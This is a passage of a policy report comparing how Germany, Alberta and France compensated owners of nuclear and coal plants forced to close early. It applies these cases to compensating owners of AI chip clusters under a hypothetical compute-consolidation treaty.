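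For protected reliance, the closest parallel to the 2002 volumes would be a formal promise made as part of consolidation, such as a promise that a data center could stay open until 2035 if its owner installed the required security equipment. If the government closed the site in 2031, the owner would have a strong claim. The claim would be weaker under a treaty like MIRI's, because owners would know from the start that inspectors may demand further consolidation at any time.

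Plan A's capability limit, which the two governments would raise over time, resembles the 2010 extension. If they raised it and then lowered it within months, a company could not expect payment for the training runs it had planned. It could ask for the cost of equipment it bought between the vote to raise the limit and the first official warning of a reversal. According to the court, only a vote in parliament creates trust in a new law, so a politician's support for building more data centers would not be enough. The court also noted that even a bill can undermine trust in the existing law. A company that bought chips after the government introduced a consolidation bill would therefore have a weaker claim than one that bought them earlier.

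The judgment would also limit how much compensation owners could receive. The constitution does not protect prospects of revenue and profit, so a developer would have little chance of being compensated for the earnings it expected from a model it had not yet built. An owner could still object if the rules burdened it more than its competitors without a good reason, for instance if one laboratory could finish a training run and another had to stop. A government outside the EU that owned a cluster might not get a hearing, because it could not use the argument that got Vattenfall one.

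Delay would hurt chip owners more than it hurt the utilities. At the 30 percent annual fall in computing prices used earlier, a cluster that cost $10 million would be worth about $400,000 after nine years. The law would therefore have to fix the date on which the state values the chips. If it also made owners look for a private buyer first, it would have to set in advance what price they must accept.

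## The Vattenfall arbitration and the 2021 nuclear settlement

On 14 May 2012 Vattenfall filed a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, in addition to its case before the Constitutional Court. The treaty lets foreign energy investors take a state to international arbitration. RWE, E.ON and EnBW could not do this because they were German companies. Vattenfall had already used the treaty in 2009, in a dispute over its Moorburg coal plant in Hamburg.

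The Swedish company Vattenfall and four German companies in its group, including the operators of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, claimed €4.7 billion, according to the UN trade and development body's case record, *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. They accused Germany of indirect expropriation, which means destroying most of a property's value while leaving the owner with the title. The Constitutional Court later refused to treat such a loss as expropriation, but its definition did not bind arbitrators applying a treaty. An owner whose expropriation claim fails in a national court may therefore still have a claim under a treaty that defines expropriation more broadly.

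### Nine and a half years without a ruling

The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution, administered the case. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) shows that the case moved slowly. The parties took seven months to form a tribunal of three arbitrators. Vattenfall's appointee resigned in January 2013 after Germany had repeatedly questioned his disclosures, and the case stopped until a replacement took over. In July 2013, the tribunal rejected Germany's request to dismiss two claims about a tax on nuclear fuel as plainly without merit.

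Vattenfall filed its main brief that September, with statements from eight witnesses and reports from four experts. Germany answered 11 months later with three witnesses and five experts. It also asked for a separate ruling on jurisdiction first, but the tribunal refused. After the first hearing, the two sides went through further rounds of argument on the Constitutional Court's judgment, EU law and damages. Germany tried twice to disqualify the arbitrators and failed, and a second hearing followed.

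The arbitrators never ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty, although the parties had argued over damages. In 2014 the arbitrators had offered to decide liability first and damages later, but neither side took up the offer. They ended the case on 9 November 2021 because the parties had settled. In their final order, they blamed the case's "extraordinary length" on its complexity and on how both sides had conducted it.

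Germany's broadest objection was that EU law barred the case. In March 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea*, a dispute between a Dutch insurer and Slovakia. It held that two member states may not send investors' claims to arbitrators who might have to interpret EU law but cannot refer questions to the court. Germany argued that this rule also covered claims under the Energy Charter Treaty by an investor from one member state against another. The tribunal rejected this argument on 31 August 2018, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*.

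The two sides never agreed on this point, and their settlement contract records both views. In September 2021 the Court of Justice adopted Germany's position in *Komstroy*, a case about Moldova. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* reports that German courts later declared RWE's treaty claim over the Dutch coal phase-out inadmissible. A Swedish company could not count on treaty arbitration against Germany today, though an investor from outside the EU might still be able to use it under another treaty.

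Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defence in the arbitration by the end of April 2021, according to BMU (2021), a report by the environment ministry to a parliamentary committee. This included €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants to work out what the plants were worth. The government put its own staff costs for negotiating the settlement at €35,316, for three five-hour meetings plus preparation. That figure is a routine estimate, and the negotiators could draw on years of expert evidence. Even so, the negotiations set the compensation, while the arbitration ended without an award.

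### What each company received

The ministries and the four utilities announced the settlement on 5 March 2021 and signed the contract on 25 March. The Bundesregierung published the contract as *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021).

| Federal payments, in millions of euros | Unusable volumes | Wasted investments | Total |
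|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

RWE's figure is 25.9 TWh multiplied by €33.22 per megawatt-hour, or €860.4 million. Vattenfall's unusable volume was 48.36 TWh. The state paid the full rate for 35.36 TWh of this but only a €19.30 top-up per megawatt-hour on the 13 TWh that PreussenElektra bought. Dividing the state's payment to Vattenfall by the full rate therefore understates the volume, at 42.9 TWh. Including PreussenElektra's €181 million, Vattenfall received €1.606 billion.

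The negotiators calculated the volume by following the Constitutional Court's approach of treating each company as a group. They started with Vattenfall's half of Krümmel's 88.2 TWh and deducted 3.1 TWh that the company could still generate at Brokdorf, where it held a 20 percent share. They then added Vattenfall's two-thirds share of Brunsbüttel's 11 TWh.

The payments for wasted investments were about half of the roughly €280 million that BMU says the companies had applied for under the failed 2018 law.

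### How the government arrived at €33.22

The court had given no formula for the compensation. According to BMU, the government and the utilities disagreed about the method but eventually used the profit that a typical producer could have made by generating the lost electricity. They subtracted the costs of an actual reactor from market electricity prices and converted the yearly surpluses into a single present value. The result was €23.25 per megawatt-hour after tax, equivalent to €33.22 before tax at a rate of 30 percent.

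This is a form of forgone profit. The constitution does not protect expected profits, but it did protect the 2002 volume, and the profit was a way of valuing that volume. According to Vattenfall's comment on the draft law, *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the calculation used what PreussenElektra could earn between 2019 and 2022 by generating its own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel volumes in its own reactors, rather than what Krümmel would have earned. The rate was meant to put the two disadvantaged companies in the same position as their competitor.

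In 2019 PreussenElektra agreed to pay Vattenfall €27.83 per megawatt-hour for some of Krümmel's volume. Vattenfall considered this too low because it had agreed under pressure from the 2018 law. PreussenElektra thought it should pay nothing, or at most €8.16. These positions were so far apart that they would have given a government little help in finding a market price.

In *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen*, the energy economist Irrek (2021) tried to check the rate from public data. He averaged electricity prices from August 2011 to the end of 2022 and got €43.11 per megawatt-hour. He then subtracted €27.52 in cash costs, taken from Brokdorf's accounts, which left a surplus of €15.59 before tax, less than half the agreed rate. At €15.59 per megawatt-hour, the state would have owed about €980 million for the lost volumes instead of €2.286 billion.

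Irrek calls his estimate rough. He had no access to the companies' internal accounts and did not discount the yearly amounts. Still, at his average price, a surplus of €33.22 would leave only about €10 for costs, and he puts fuel and other supplies alone at €18.64. The government must therefore have used considerably higher prices or made some adjustment that outsiders cannot see. The auditing firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton checked the calculation for the government and found it plausible. BMU lists the inputs but not their values, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell who is right.

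### What the companies gave up

In return for the money, the companies ended every legal proceeding over the 2011 and 2018 laws, including the arbitration, Vattenfall's complaint to the European Commission and PreussenElektra's suit over Krümmel. Each side paid its own legal costs and half of the tribunal's. The companies also promised not to challenge the new law or the contract, and to stop their subsidiaries from doing so. A company that started a new treaty arbitration over either would lose its whole payment and owe interest on it. The companies kept the right to sue if the state failed to pay.

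The companies also accepted compensation for a fixed volume of electricity, so an owner would get nothing extra if its reactor broke down and could not use its remaining allowance before the closing date.

The day before the announcement, the tribunal ordered Vattenfall to hand over documents. The contract postponed that duty until the arbitration resumed, which it never did, so the public learned less about the plants' value than an award might have revealed. Legal questions also stayed open. GroJIL's *Vattenfall Dispute Settled* (2021), a law journal blog post, mentions the question of whether a company can bring a treaty claim without having substantive rights under the treaty.

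The 2018 law had failed over state aid, so this time the government did not make the law's start depend on the European Commission. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the bill that implemented the settlement, set 31 October 2021 as the date. The Commission had confirmed that Germany did not need to formally notify it of the payments if they stayed within what the Constitutional Court required. Germany could therefore pay the companies at once, but they would have to repay the money with interest if the Commission or an EU court later found that it was unlawful aid.

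The payments fell due a month after the law took effect, ten years and almost four months after the closures became law.

### Whether the arbitration raised the price

Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion and received €1.606 billion, including PreussenElektra's share, which was 34 percent of its claim. At the settlement's rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, the claim would correspond to about 141 TWh, almost three times the volume Vattenfall could not use, so it must have covered other losses or valued the electricity much more highly. The Constitutional Court's rulings entitled Vattenfall to an adequate settlement for the lost volumes but did not specify an amount.

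Some evidence suggests that the arbitration pushed the price up. The 2018 law had budgeted for less than €1 billion in payments for lost volumes, and the settlement cost more than twice that. Germany faced a claim much larger than what it eventually paid, and it insisted on a ban on further arbitration. Jochen Flasbarth, a state secretary in the environment ministry, publicly called the settlement significantly lower than the sum at stake in the Washington arbitration, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

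BMU told parliament that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. But the ministry had a legal reason to say so, because any payment beyond what the Constitutional Court required might have counted as state aid.

RWE offers better evidence, because it had no treaty claim against Germany and received the same rate. The arbitration could still have affected that rate, since the government could hardly have paid the two companies different rates for the same loss. But having to pay both the same rate made any concession to Vattenfall expensive, as each extra euro per megawatt-hour would have cost €48 million for Vattenfall's volumes and another €26 million for RWE's.

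The domestic rulings also explain much of the increase since 2018. The earlier law had counted on private sales to reduce how much the state would have to pay. Once PreussenElektra could use its own half of Krümmel's volume for free, it needed to buy less from Vattenfall, and the state had to pay for more. The timing also points to the rulings. The arbitration had run for more than eight years without producing a deal, and the deal came less than six months after the 2020 court order. The bill cites the risk of more litigation as a reason for settling and describes at length the uncertainty about which law would satisfy the court.

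The domestic rulings are therefore enough to explain who received money and for which losses. The arbitration may have made the government more willing to accept a generous rate, but this is a guess without the values used to calculate the €33.22.

Most reactions were about the price. The environmental group BUND welcomed the agreement but thought the compensation was much too high. Irrek pointed out that the court had objected to the conditions in the 2018 law, not the amount, so a lower payment might have been constitutional. Environment minister Svenja Schulze said the price was well below what the companies had originally demanded, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*.

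Vattenfall called the settlement a conservative but acceptable implementation of the court's decisions. It mainly complained that the rate included no interest for the years since 2011. The contract treats any claim to interest as settled, and BMU says the payments take interest into account. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the rate used electricity prices from 2019 onward and Vattenfall would not have earned all of the money in 2011. RWE said the agreement brought legal certainty and would strengthen confidence in Germany as a place to invest, according to S&P Global (2021).

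### A ten-year dispute over chips

The German negotiators could value electricity volumes at recent prices because a megawatt-hour does not become obsolete. With chips, the same method would reward a government for delaying settlement. If it took the 320 H100s from the earlier example when they were worth $4.9 million and settled ten years later at that year's prices, it would pay only about $140,000.

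A fixed valuation date would remove most of that incentive only if the state also paid interest. At 3 percent a year, $4.9 million grows to $6.6 million over ten years, so a waiver of interest like the one in the German contract would cost the owner $1.7 million.

Some remedies that helped the utilities would be of little use to chip owners. The Constitutional Court had allowed extra running time as an alternative to payment, and this was still valuable to the utilities in 2016, but the right to train models on ten-year-old chips would be worth very little. To use the chips while they were still valuable, an owner would need an early court order suspending the measure, which judges might refuse if the government argued that delay was dangerous.

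Legal costs would also limit who could afford to sue. Germany spent €25.5 million on the Vattenfall case, about $30 million at the time and roughly the 2025 price of 1,000 H100s. The MIRI treaty would relocate even clusters smaller than that, and few of their owners could pay for such an expensive dispute. A company with 100,000 H100s could, and it might hope to recover lost earnings as well as the price of the hardware. If owners had to sue for compensation, most of it would probably go to the largest ones.

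A government could avoid part of this by publishing a price for each chip model and age, paying that amount when it takes the chips, and letting owners sue only for anything more they believe they are owed. It would have to decide in advance whether owners who accepted the money had to waive further claims. A small owner who needed cash would have little choice but to sign such a waiver. Without one, the government would pay early and still face the lawsuits, including treaty claims from foreign companies with data centers on its territory.

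## Negotiated payments to a few owners: German lignite, Alberta coal and Fessenheim

An auction can reveal the lowest payment an owner would accept for closing a plant, but only if several owners compete. Germany held auctions for its hard-coal plants but negotiated payments for its lignite plants, because two companies owned nearly all of them. The Canadian province of Alberta negotiated with three companies, and the French government with one. Germany agreed on lump sums, Alberta paid part of each plant's book value, and France tied part of its payment to electricity prices after the closure.

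### Lump sums for German lignite

Lignite is a soft brown coal with too little energy per tonne to be worth transporting far, so each plant burns coal from a nearby mine. Closing a plant therefore also affects its mine, which needs years of planning. Germany gave this as one reason for not holding an auction, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). The other was that RWE and LEAG together controlled 90 percent of lignite capacity, so there would have been little competition.

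In 2020 the German government agreed to pay two lignite companies €4.35 billion. RWE, whose lignite plants are in the Rhineland, would get €2.6 billion, and LEAG, in the eastern region of Lusatia, €1.75 billion. In return, the companies accepted a closing date for every plant, the last in 2038, and gave up the right to sue in German courts or before arbitrators. Lexxion's *The European Commission’s opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case*, a legal commentary, argues that Germany's bad experience with the nuclear lawsuits gave it a strong reason to settle.

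Germany justified the payments by citing the profits the companies would lose and the extra cost of replanning and restoring mines that closed early, but it did not say how much was for each. The think tank FÖS (2020) complained that the public could not tell which losses the state was paying for. RWE estimated its loss at €8.7 billion, of which €5.5 billion was lost profit and €3.2 billion was extra costs. Its agreed payment was 30 percent of the total.

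The calculation became public only through a lawsuit. A draft law of January 2020 referred to an annex for the payment formula. According to Greenpeace (2021), the annex was blank when the government asked associations to comment, and the government did not publish it later. Greenpeace sued the economics ministry under environmental information law, obtained the formula and asked Ember, an energy think tank, to check it.

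Ember's *Offenlegung der Berechnungen der deutschen Regierung* found three assumptions that inflated the result. The government chose electricity and carbon prices that made lignite look too profitable. It assumed that closing a plant saves no fixed costs, although the owner no longer has to staff or maintain it. It also counted four or five years of lost profit per plant, while the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, considered three years the maximum. Correcting any one of these assumptions would roughly halve the compensation. Correcting all three would reduce it to €343 million, €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG.

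The Öko-Institut's own estimate was much higher. The institute proposed a rule adjusting the payment to electricity and carbon prices, and FÖS reports that RWE would have received between €1.66 billion and €2.66 billion under it, depending on the cost of replanning the mines. The agreed €2.6 billion is near the top of that range. Öko-Institut's *Assessment of the planned compensation payments* concluded that the lump sum for LEAG was not justified under any foreseeable conditions.

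These estimates depended heavily on the carbon price, because power plants in the EU must buy an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The government's model used projections from 2018, before the price rose sharply. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, calculated that by 2039 allowances would cost RWE €19.5 billion and LEAG €39 billion, leaving neither company able to make a profit.

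A lignite plant emits roughly one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so the electricity price minus the carbon price is approximately what its owner has left for other costs and profit.

| German averages | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, € per megawatt-hour | 30.5 | 96.8 | 235.4 |
| Carbon allowance, € per tonne | 25 | 53 | 81 |
| Left for mining, running costs and profit, € | 5.5 | 43.8 | 154.4 |

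Mining costs about €15 per megawatt-hour of electricity, so a plant selling at the average price of 2020 would have lost money. In 2022 it would have been extremely profitable. Carbon became much more expensive, as the critics had predicted, but electricity prices rose even faster after Russia cut gas supplies and invaded Ukraine.

### What the European Commission approved

In March 2021 the Commission opened a state-aid investigation because it doubted that the sums were proportionate. Germany had assumed that the plants could run for another 48 to 70 years without the closure law, although most of RWE's units dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Germany had provided data for only two individual units and had not tested how much different inputs would change the result. LEAG's lost profits exceeded its compensation only if the company would otherwise have expanded its mines into two new areas.

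In October 2022, during the investigation, RWE agreed to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. In return, it could run two older units for 15 months longer during the energy crisis. Its compensation stayed at €2.6 billion.

Germany then submitted a much narrower calculation, which covered only eight units that closed between the end of 2021 and March 2025 and counted at most three years of lost profit for each. It used prices from the futures market, where a power company can sell electricity and buy carbon allowances up to three years ahead. The lost profits had a present value of €2.2 billion. The compensation, which RWE would receive in instalments until the end of 2029, had a present value of €1.7 billion. Germany therefore did not need to claim anything for the mines or for the units that closed later.

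The Commission approved the payment to RWE in December 2023. Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* reports that the Commission considered the aid necessary because the plants were profitable and RWE needed an incentive to close them.

Eight local energy companies objected that Germany was using wartime prices to justify a sum it had promised under completely different conditions. They had a point, since Germany settled on the amount two years before it had a calculation to support it. But RWE could have locked in those prices if its plants had stayed open, so the loss was real even though nobody had foreseen it.

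RWE would have received far less under a rule based on book value. It would have fully depreciated 14 of its 16 units by their closing dates. The two newest units would have had a combined book value, excluding land, of about €570 million in March 2030, or 22 percent of the compensation.

LEAG's plants close between 2028 and 2038, too late for futures prices to show what they would have earned. The Commission therefore insisted that Germany pay the company in phases to avoid overcompensation, according to Leuschner (2025), and approved a maximum of €1.75 billion in November 2025. About €1.2 billion of this is for social costs and for repurposing the mines, as World Energy reported at the time of a provisional deal in 2024. The remaining €550 million or so depends on lost profits, which Germany will calculate with an approved formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves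 up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. If carbon prices make lignite unprofitable, LEAG could receive little or none of that part.

### A share of book value in Alberta

Alberta decided in 2015 to end emissions from coal plants by the end of 2030. Canada's federal government had already set an end-of-life date for each plant, and 12 of the province's 18 units would close or convert to gas before 2030 anyway. The province paid only for the other six, owned by TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO.

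The contract with TransAlta (Government of Alberta, 2016) includes the formula, which multiplies a plant's net book value in 2016 by the share of the plant's remaining life that falls after 2030. It deducts 10 or 20 percent depending on the type of plant, converts the result to its 2016 value at an interest rate of 3 percent, and spreads it over 14 annual payments.

The published contract leaves out the book values, so the example below uses an invented value of C$500 million. The dates are those of Genesee 3, which could have run until 2055 under federal rules.

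| Step | Result, in millions of Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Net book value in 2016 | 500 |
| Share for the 25 of 39 remaining years that fall after 2030 | 321 |
| After a deduction of 20 percent | 256 |
| Value in 2016, at 3 percent a year | 170 |
| Annual payment for 14 years | 15 |

The owner would receive C$210 million in total. The amount depends heavily on the interest rate. At the 7.5 percent that Germany used for RWE, the owner would receive only C$11 million a year for the same plant. The formula doesn't include electricity or carbon prices, so nobody had to forecast them.

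TransAlta received C$39.9 million a year, or C$558 million in total. Capital Power received C$52.4 million a year, according to Business in Edmonton. *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants* puts the total for all three companies at C$97 million a year, which leaves about C$5 million a year for ATCO. Alberta funded the payments from its carbon price on industry, according to *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta* (Capkun, 2016).

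To keep receiving its payments, TransAlta had to invest a minimum amount in Alberta's electricity business every year, keep its head office and a minimum number of employees in the province, and support affected workers and communities. The province could inspect the company's records and reduce the payments if the book values were too high. If TransAlta broke a condition and did not fix the breach within 90 days, the province could stop paying. TransAlta would have to repay everything if it burned coal after 2030.

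Both sides acknowledged that Alberta had no legal duty to compensate TransAlta, which makes the contract less useful as a precedent for other owners. The company also agreed not to sue over the phase-out. In return, the province promised to pay TransAlta the difference if it offered Capital Power or ATCO a formula that would have given TransAlta at least C$5 million more over the 14 years. TransAlta therefore had less reason to wait to see what the others would get before signing.

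The contract bans only coal emissions, so owners could convert their plants to gas and keep receiving payments. TransAlta switched its Keephills plant to gas in 2021, and in February 2026 it announced plans to power a new data center there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TransAlta signs Alberta data centre deal with CPP Investments and Brookfield* (2026). Capital Power's chief executive said in 2016 that the settlement recognized the potential for conversion to gas. The deductions of 10 and 20 percent may reflect this, but the contract does not explain them.

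The formula also did not cover mines. Westmoreland, an American company, owned mines that supplied some of the plants and would lose those customers, but Alberta offered it nothing. Westmoreland brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), arguing that Alberta had paid three local companies, two of which also had interests in coal mines, and excluded a foreign one.

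By the time the arbitrators considered the claim, Westmoreland had gone through bankruptcy and a new company had taken over the mines. The arbitrators dismissed the new company's claim in January 2022 because it had not owned the mines when Alberta made its decision. They did not rule on whether the province had treated the foreign owner unfairly.

### Electricity prices until 2041 at Fessenheim

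Fessenheim, in Alsace, was France's oldest operating nuclear plant. A 2015 law capped the country's nuclear capacity at 63.2 gigawatts, and EDF, the only nuclear plant operator in France, was already close to the limit. To get permission to run the new reactor it was building at Flamanville, EDF had to give up the same amount of capacity elsewhere. France's Constitutional Council had ruled that EDF could claim compensation for losses caused by the cap.

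The French state and EDF signed an agreement in September 2019, and the two Fessenheim reactors closed in 2020. The European Commission's *Aide d’État SA.61116 (2021/N)* (2021) describes a fixed payment of €370.2 million for costs that EDF would have to pay sooner because of the early closure.

- €192.8 million for decommissioning and nuclear waste
- €105.6 million for running the site between closure and dismantling
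- €64.8 million for redeploying staff
- €6.5 million for a tax on nuclear sites

EDF would have paid most of these costs eventually, but paying them sooner is more expensive because the company loses years of returns on the money it has set aside.

The variable payment covers profits EDF would have made until 2041, when the plant would have been due for its sixth ten-year safety inspection. The state will calculate revenue from actual electricity prices, including regulated ones, and from the plant's average output over 25 years, excluding its four best and four worst years. It will then deduct operating costs, investment and corporate tax. Early estimates ranged from nothing to €553 million.

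The plant might have closed before 2041 even without the agreement, so the negotiators divided the time until then into four periods and gave each a probability that the plant would still have been running. The public version of the decision leaves out these probabilities, but if one were 60 percent and EDF lost €100 million in a year of that period, the state would owe it €60 million. For the years after 2031, the state will also multiply the payment by the share of similar French reactors still operating in 2041. If three-quarters of them were, the €60 million would become €45 million.

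The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, thought these terms might favor EDF. It doubted that a judge would have accepted similar probabilities, especially for the years after 2031, when the plant would probably have closed because of its age. It also noted that when the state closed hazardous industrial sites for public safety, French judges had made it pay only about 30 percent of the loss. The court acknowledged that no case was directly comparable, so nobody knows what EDF would have won in court.

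A French Senate report recommended giving parliament an annual account of the agreement's cost. The state owned 84 percent of EDF, so most of any overpayment would have stayed with the state, and the rest would have gone to private investors.

The French government also found that closing the plant after 2020 would have increased the compensation. EDF would have had to make safety investments to keep the reactors running, and those investments would have lost their value when the plant closed.

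### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

The table shows how the three formulas divide the risk for the coal plant from the earlier example, which has a book value of $375 million and 15 years of expected profits. It gives present values at an 8 percent discount rate and assumes that the lump sum equals the expected profit and that the indexed payment follows prices exactly.

| Actual profit without the closure | Owner's loss, millions of dollars | Lump sum | Book value | Indexed payment |
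|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 514 | 375 | 0 |
| $60 million a year | 514 | 514 | 375 | 514 |
| $120 million a year | 1,027 | 514 | 375 | 1,027 |

With a lump sum, the state knows what it will spend, and the owner can plan and borrow against the money. But the state overpays if the plant would have become unprofitable anyway, and the owner loses out if prices rise. Both sides also have a reason to argue over the forecast used to set the sum, and the public may not be able to check it, as the German case showed.

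Book value requires no forecast, but the state pays the same $375 million in all three cases. Disputes are more likely to be about accounting.

Under an indexed payment, the state bears the risk of high prices and the owner loses nothing if they fall. But the state may not know the final bill for decades. At the end of 2019, the French government valued the variable payment for Fessenheim at zero in its accounts. The sharp rise in European electricity prices two years later probably made it worth more, although regulated prices limit the effect. LEAG's deal reduces this uncertainty by capping the total, and the company bears any loss above the cap.

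Indexing also requires governments and owners to accept that a deal is not final. EU guidelines from 2022 generally call for updated compensation if a plant closes more than three years after the state grants the aid. RWE objected that updates would destroy the legal certainty it had bargained for, and that a court would not revise damages years later. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, replied that the state was already paying in annual instalments and could adjust them to market conditions, up to a maximum. This would probably have worked for most of the lost profits, but the cost of replanning mines does not rise and fall with electricity prices.

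### Formulas for the largest chip owners

A few companies own most of the largest clusters of AI chips, so a government that wanted to buy or relocate those clusters would probably have to negotiate too. We can only infer how these formulas would work for chips.

Alberta's formula would be the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company bought 100,000 H100s for $3.1 billion two years ago, depreciates them over five years, and must hand them over in one year. Their book value today is $1.9 billion, and two of their three remaining years fall after the handover, so the company would receive $1.25 billion before any deductions. That is fairly close to the $1.07 billion the same computing power would cost new at the handover, if prices fall by 30 percent a year.

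But if the company depreciated the same chips over six years, it would receive $1.56 billion. Alberta could use federal end-of-life dates, which the owners had not chosen. Chips have no such dates, so a government would have to set one lifetime for all owners, preferably before it announced the program. It would also have to decide how to treat chips that owners had written off but still rented out.

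A lump sum for forgone profit would be hard to defend. The German government's forecast for lignite was outdated within two years, and forecasts of AI revenue are even less certain. If a government kept the calculation secret, as Germany did, other companies and the public would have reason to suspect that the largest owners had received too much.

Chips suit an indexed payment in one respect, because most of their useful life is over in a few years, so the state would not have to keep tracking prices into the 2040s. The index could follow the hourly rental price of an H100. But a few large cloud companies influence that price, and some of them would be receiving the compensation. Consolidation itself would also change the price. Germany adjusted for a similar effect when it recalculated RWE's profits, estimating that electricity would have been 3.2 percent cheaper in 2026 if the plants had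 stayed open. An agreement that moved most of the world's chips could change prices too much for anyone to make a reliable adjustment.

A mix of fixed and capped variable payments, like LEAG's, might work better. The government could pay a fixed amount for documented costs, such as transport, downtime and broken leases, and a variable amount for lost rental income up to a maximum. Profits from AI models the company never got to train would be hard to include even with the Fessenheim method, which would require estimating the probability that each training run would have succeeded. The company would know far more about those odds than the government.

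Some of Alberta's contract terms could also be useful. A promise to give early signers any better formula offered later would make companies less afraid of signing first, although it would make every later concession more expensive. Audits and repayment rules would discourage companies from misreporting book values or hiding chips. Alberta's reinvestment requirement would be riskier, because a company could spend the money on new chips outside the monitored facilities. France's experience suggests that a government should negotiate before a company's next large chip purchase, so that it doesn't have to compensate the company for those chips too.

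Data center landlords could end up in Westmoreland's position. Some chip owners rent space in data centers, and the landlord may have borrowed heavily to install power and cooling. If the government paid only for the chips and moved them elsewhere, the landlord would lose its tenant and get no compensation. A foreign landlord might then bring a treaty claim, as Westmoreland did.

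## Auctions that paid German hard-coal plants to close

Germany's hard-coal plants belonged to many owners, from national utilities to factories that made their own steam and electricity, so the government could let them compete in a closure auction. In seven rounds between September 2020 and June 2023, 41 plants won payments for giving up coal. Their combined capacity was 10.7 gigawatts (GW; one GW is 1,000 megawatts), and the payments totaled less than a fifth of the €4.35 billion promised to the lignite companies.

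### How a tender worked

The coal exit law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Reduzierung und zur Beendigung der Kohleverstromung* (2020), sets the rules. For each round, the energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced how many megawatts (MW) it wanted to close and the highest price it would pay. Owners submitted written bids in euros per MW, and the regulator opened them after the deadline. Each bid had to cover a whole plant.

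Owners with a valid permit could bid if their plant ran mainly on hard coal. Owners of lignite plants of up to 150 MW could also bid. Bidders had to show that a collective agreement covered the job losses, state their plans for the site, and give up a subsidy for replacing coal with other fuels. The law excluded owners who had already given binding notice that they would close their plants. In the first round it also excluded plants in the south, where the grid depended more on them.

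The price ceiling was €165,000 per MW in the first round, €155,000 in the second and third, and €116,000 in the fourth. It then fell by €9,000 a round to €89,000 in the seventh. The regulator treated any higher bid as a bid at the ceiling. An owner who waited for a later round could earn money from the plant in the meantime but faced a lower ceiling.

If the bids added up to more than the volume on offer, the regulator ranked them by an index:

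index = bid per MW ÷ average yearly CO2 emissions per MW

The regulator ranked bids from lowest to highest by an index, which divided the bid per MW by the plant's average annual emissions per MW over its last three calendar years. Suppose one plant's bid is €60,000 per MW and it emits 3,000 tonnes per MW a year, while another's bid is €40,000 and it emits 1,000 tonnes. The first has an index of €20 per tonne and the second €40, so the higher bid ranks first. The regulator accepted bids in this order until their total capacity met the volume on offer, and the last winner could push the total well above that volume.

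From the second round, the regulator also adjusted the ranking for plants that the grid operators needed. If such a plant left the market, customers would have to pay to keep it in reserve. The regulator therefore added a grid factor to the plant's bid, based on the average yearly cost of keeping a reserve plant ready. It multiplied that cost by 4.5 in the second round and by smaller numbers later, down to 2 in the seventh. If readiness cost €20,000 per MW a year, the first plant in the example would rank as if it had bid €150,000 in the second round. Its index would rise to €50 and the other plant would win. The factor affected only the ranking, so if the first plant won anyway, it would still receive its bid of €60,000.

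The auctions were pay-as-bid, meaning each winner received the amount it had bid. If the regulator had instead paid every winner the second plant's €40 per tonne, the first plant would have received €120,000 per MW for a closure it had offered at €60,000. Pay-as-bid avoids this, but it gives owners a reason to ask for more than they need. The bids therefore reflect what owners thought they could get, which may be much more than the least they would have accepted.

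When a round attracted too few bids, every valid bid won, however high its index. At first, the regulator added the missing volume to the next round. From the fifth round, it made up the shortfall by ordering the oldest remaining plants to close without payment. Owners who had invested heavily since 2010 could have their plants treated as up to three years younger, and plants of up to 150 MW were exempt from these orders.

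### Results of the seven rounds

| Round | Offered, MW | Awarded, MW | Ceiling, € per MW | Winning bids, € per MW | Average, € per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047–150,000 | 66,259 |
| 2 (2021) | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0–59,000 | – |
| 3 (2021) | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0–155,000 | 102,799 |
| 4 (2021) | 433 | 532 | 116,000 | 75,000–116,000 | – |
| 5 (2022) | 1,223 | 1,016 | 107,000 | 0–107,000 | 45,000 |
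| 6 (2022) | 698 | 472 | 98,000 | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 7 (2023) | 542 | 280 | 89,000 | 45,000–85,200 | – |

The first round cost about €317 million, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity from coal* (2020). All seven rounds together cost an estimated €680 million to €800 million. The averages for three rounds are missing, so the range runs from the total if every winner in those rounds received the lowest winning bid to the total if every winner received the highest.

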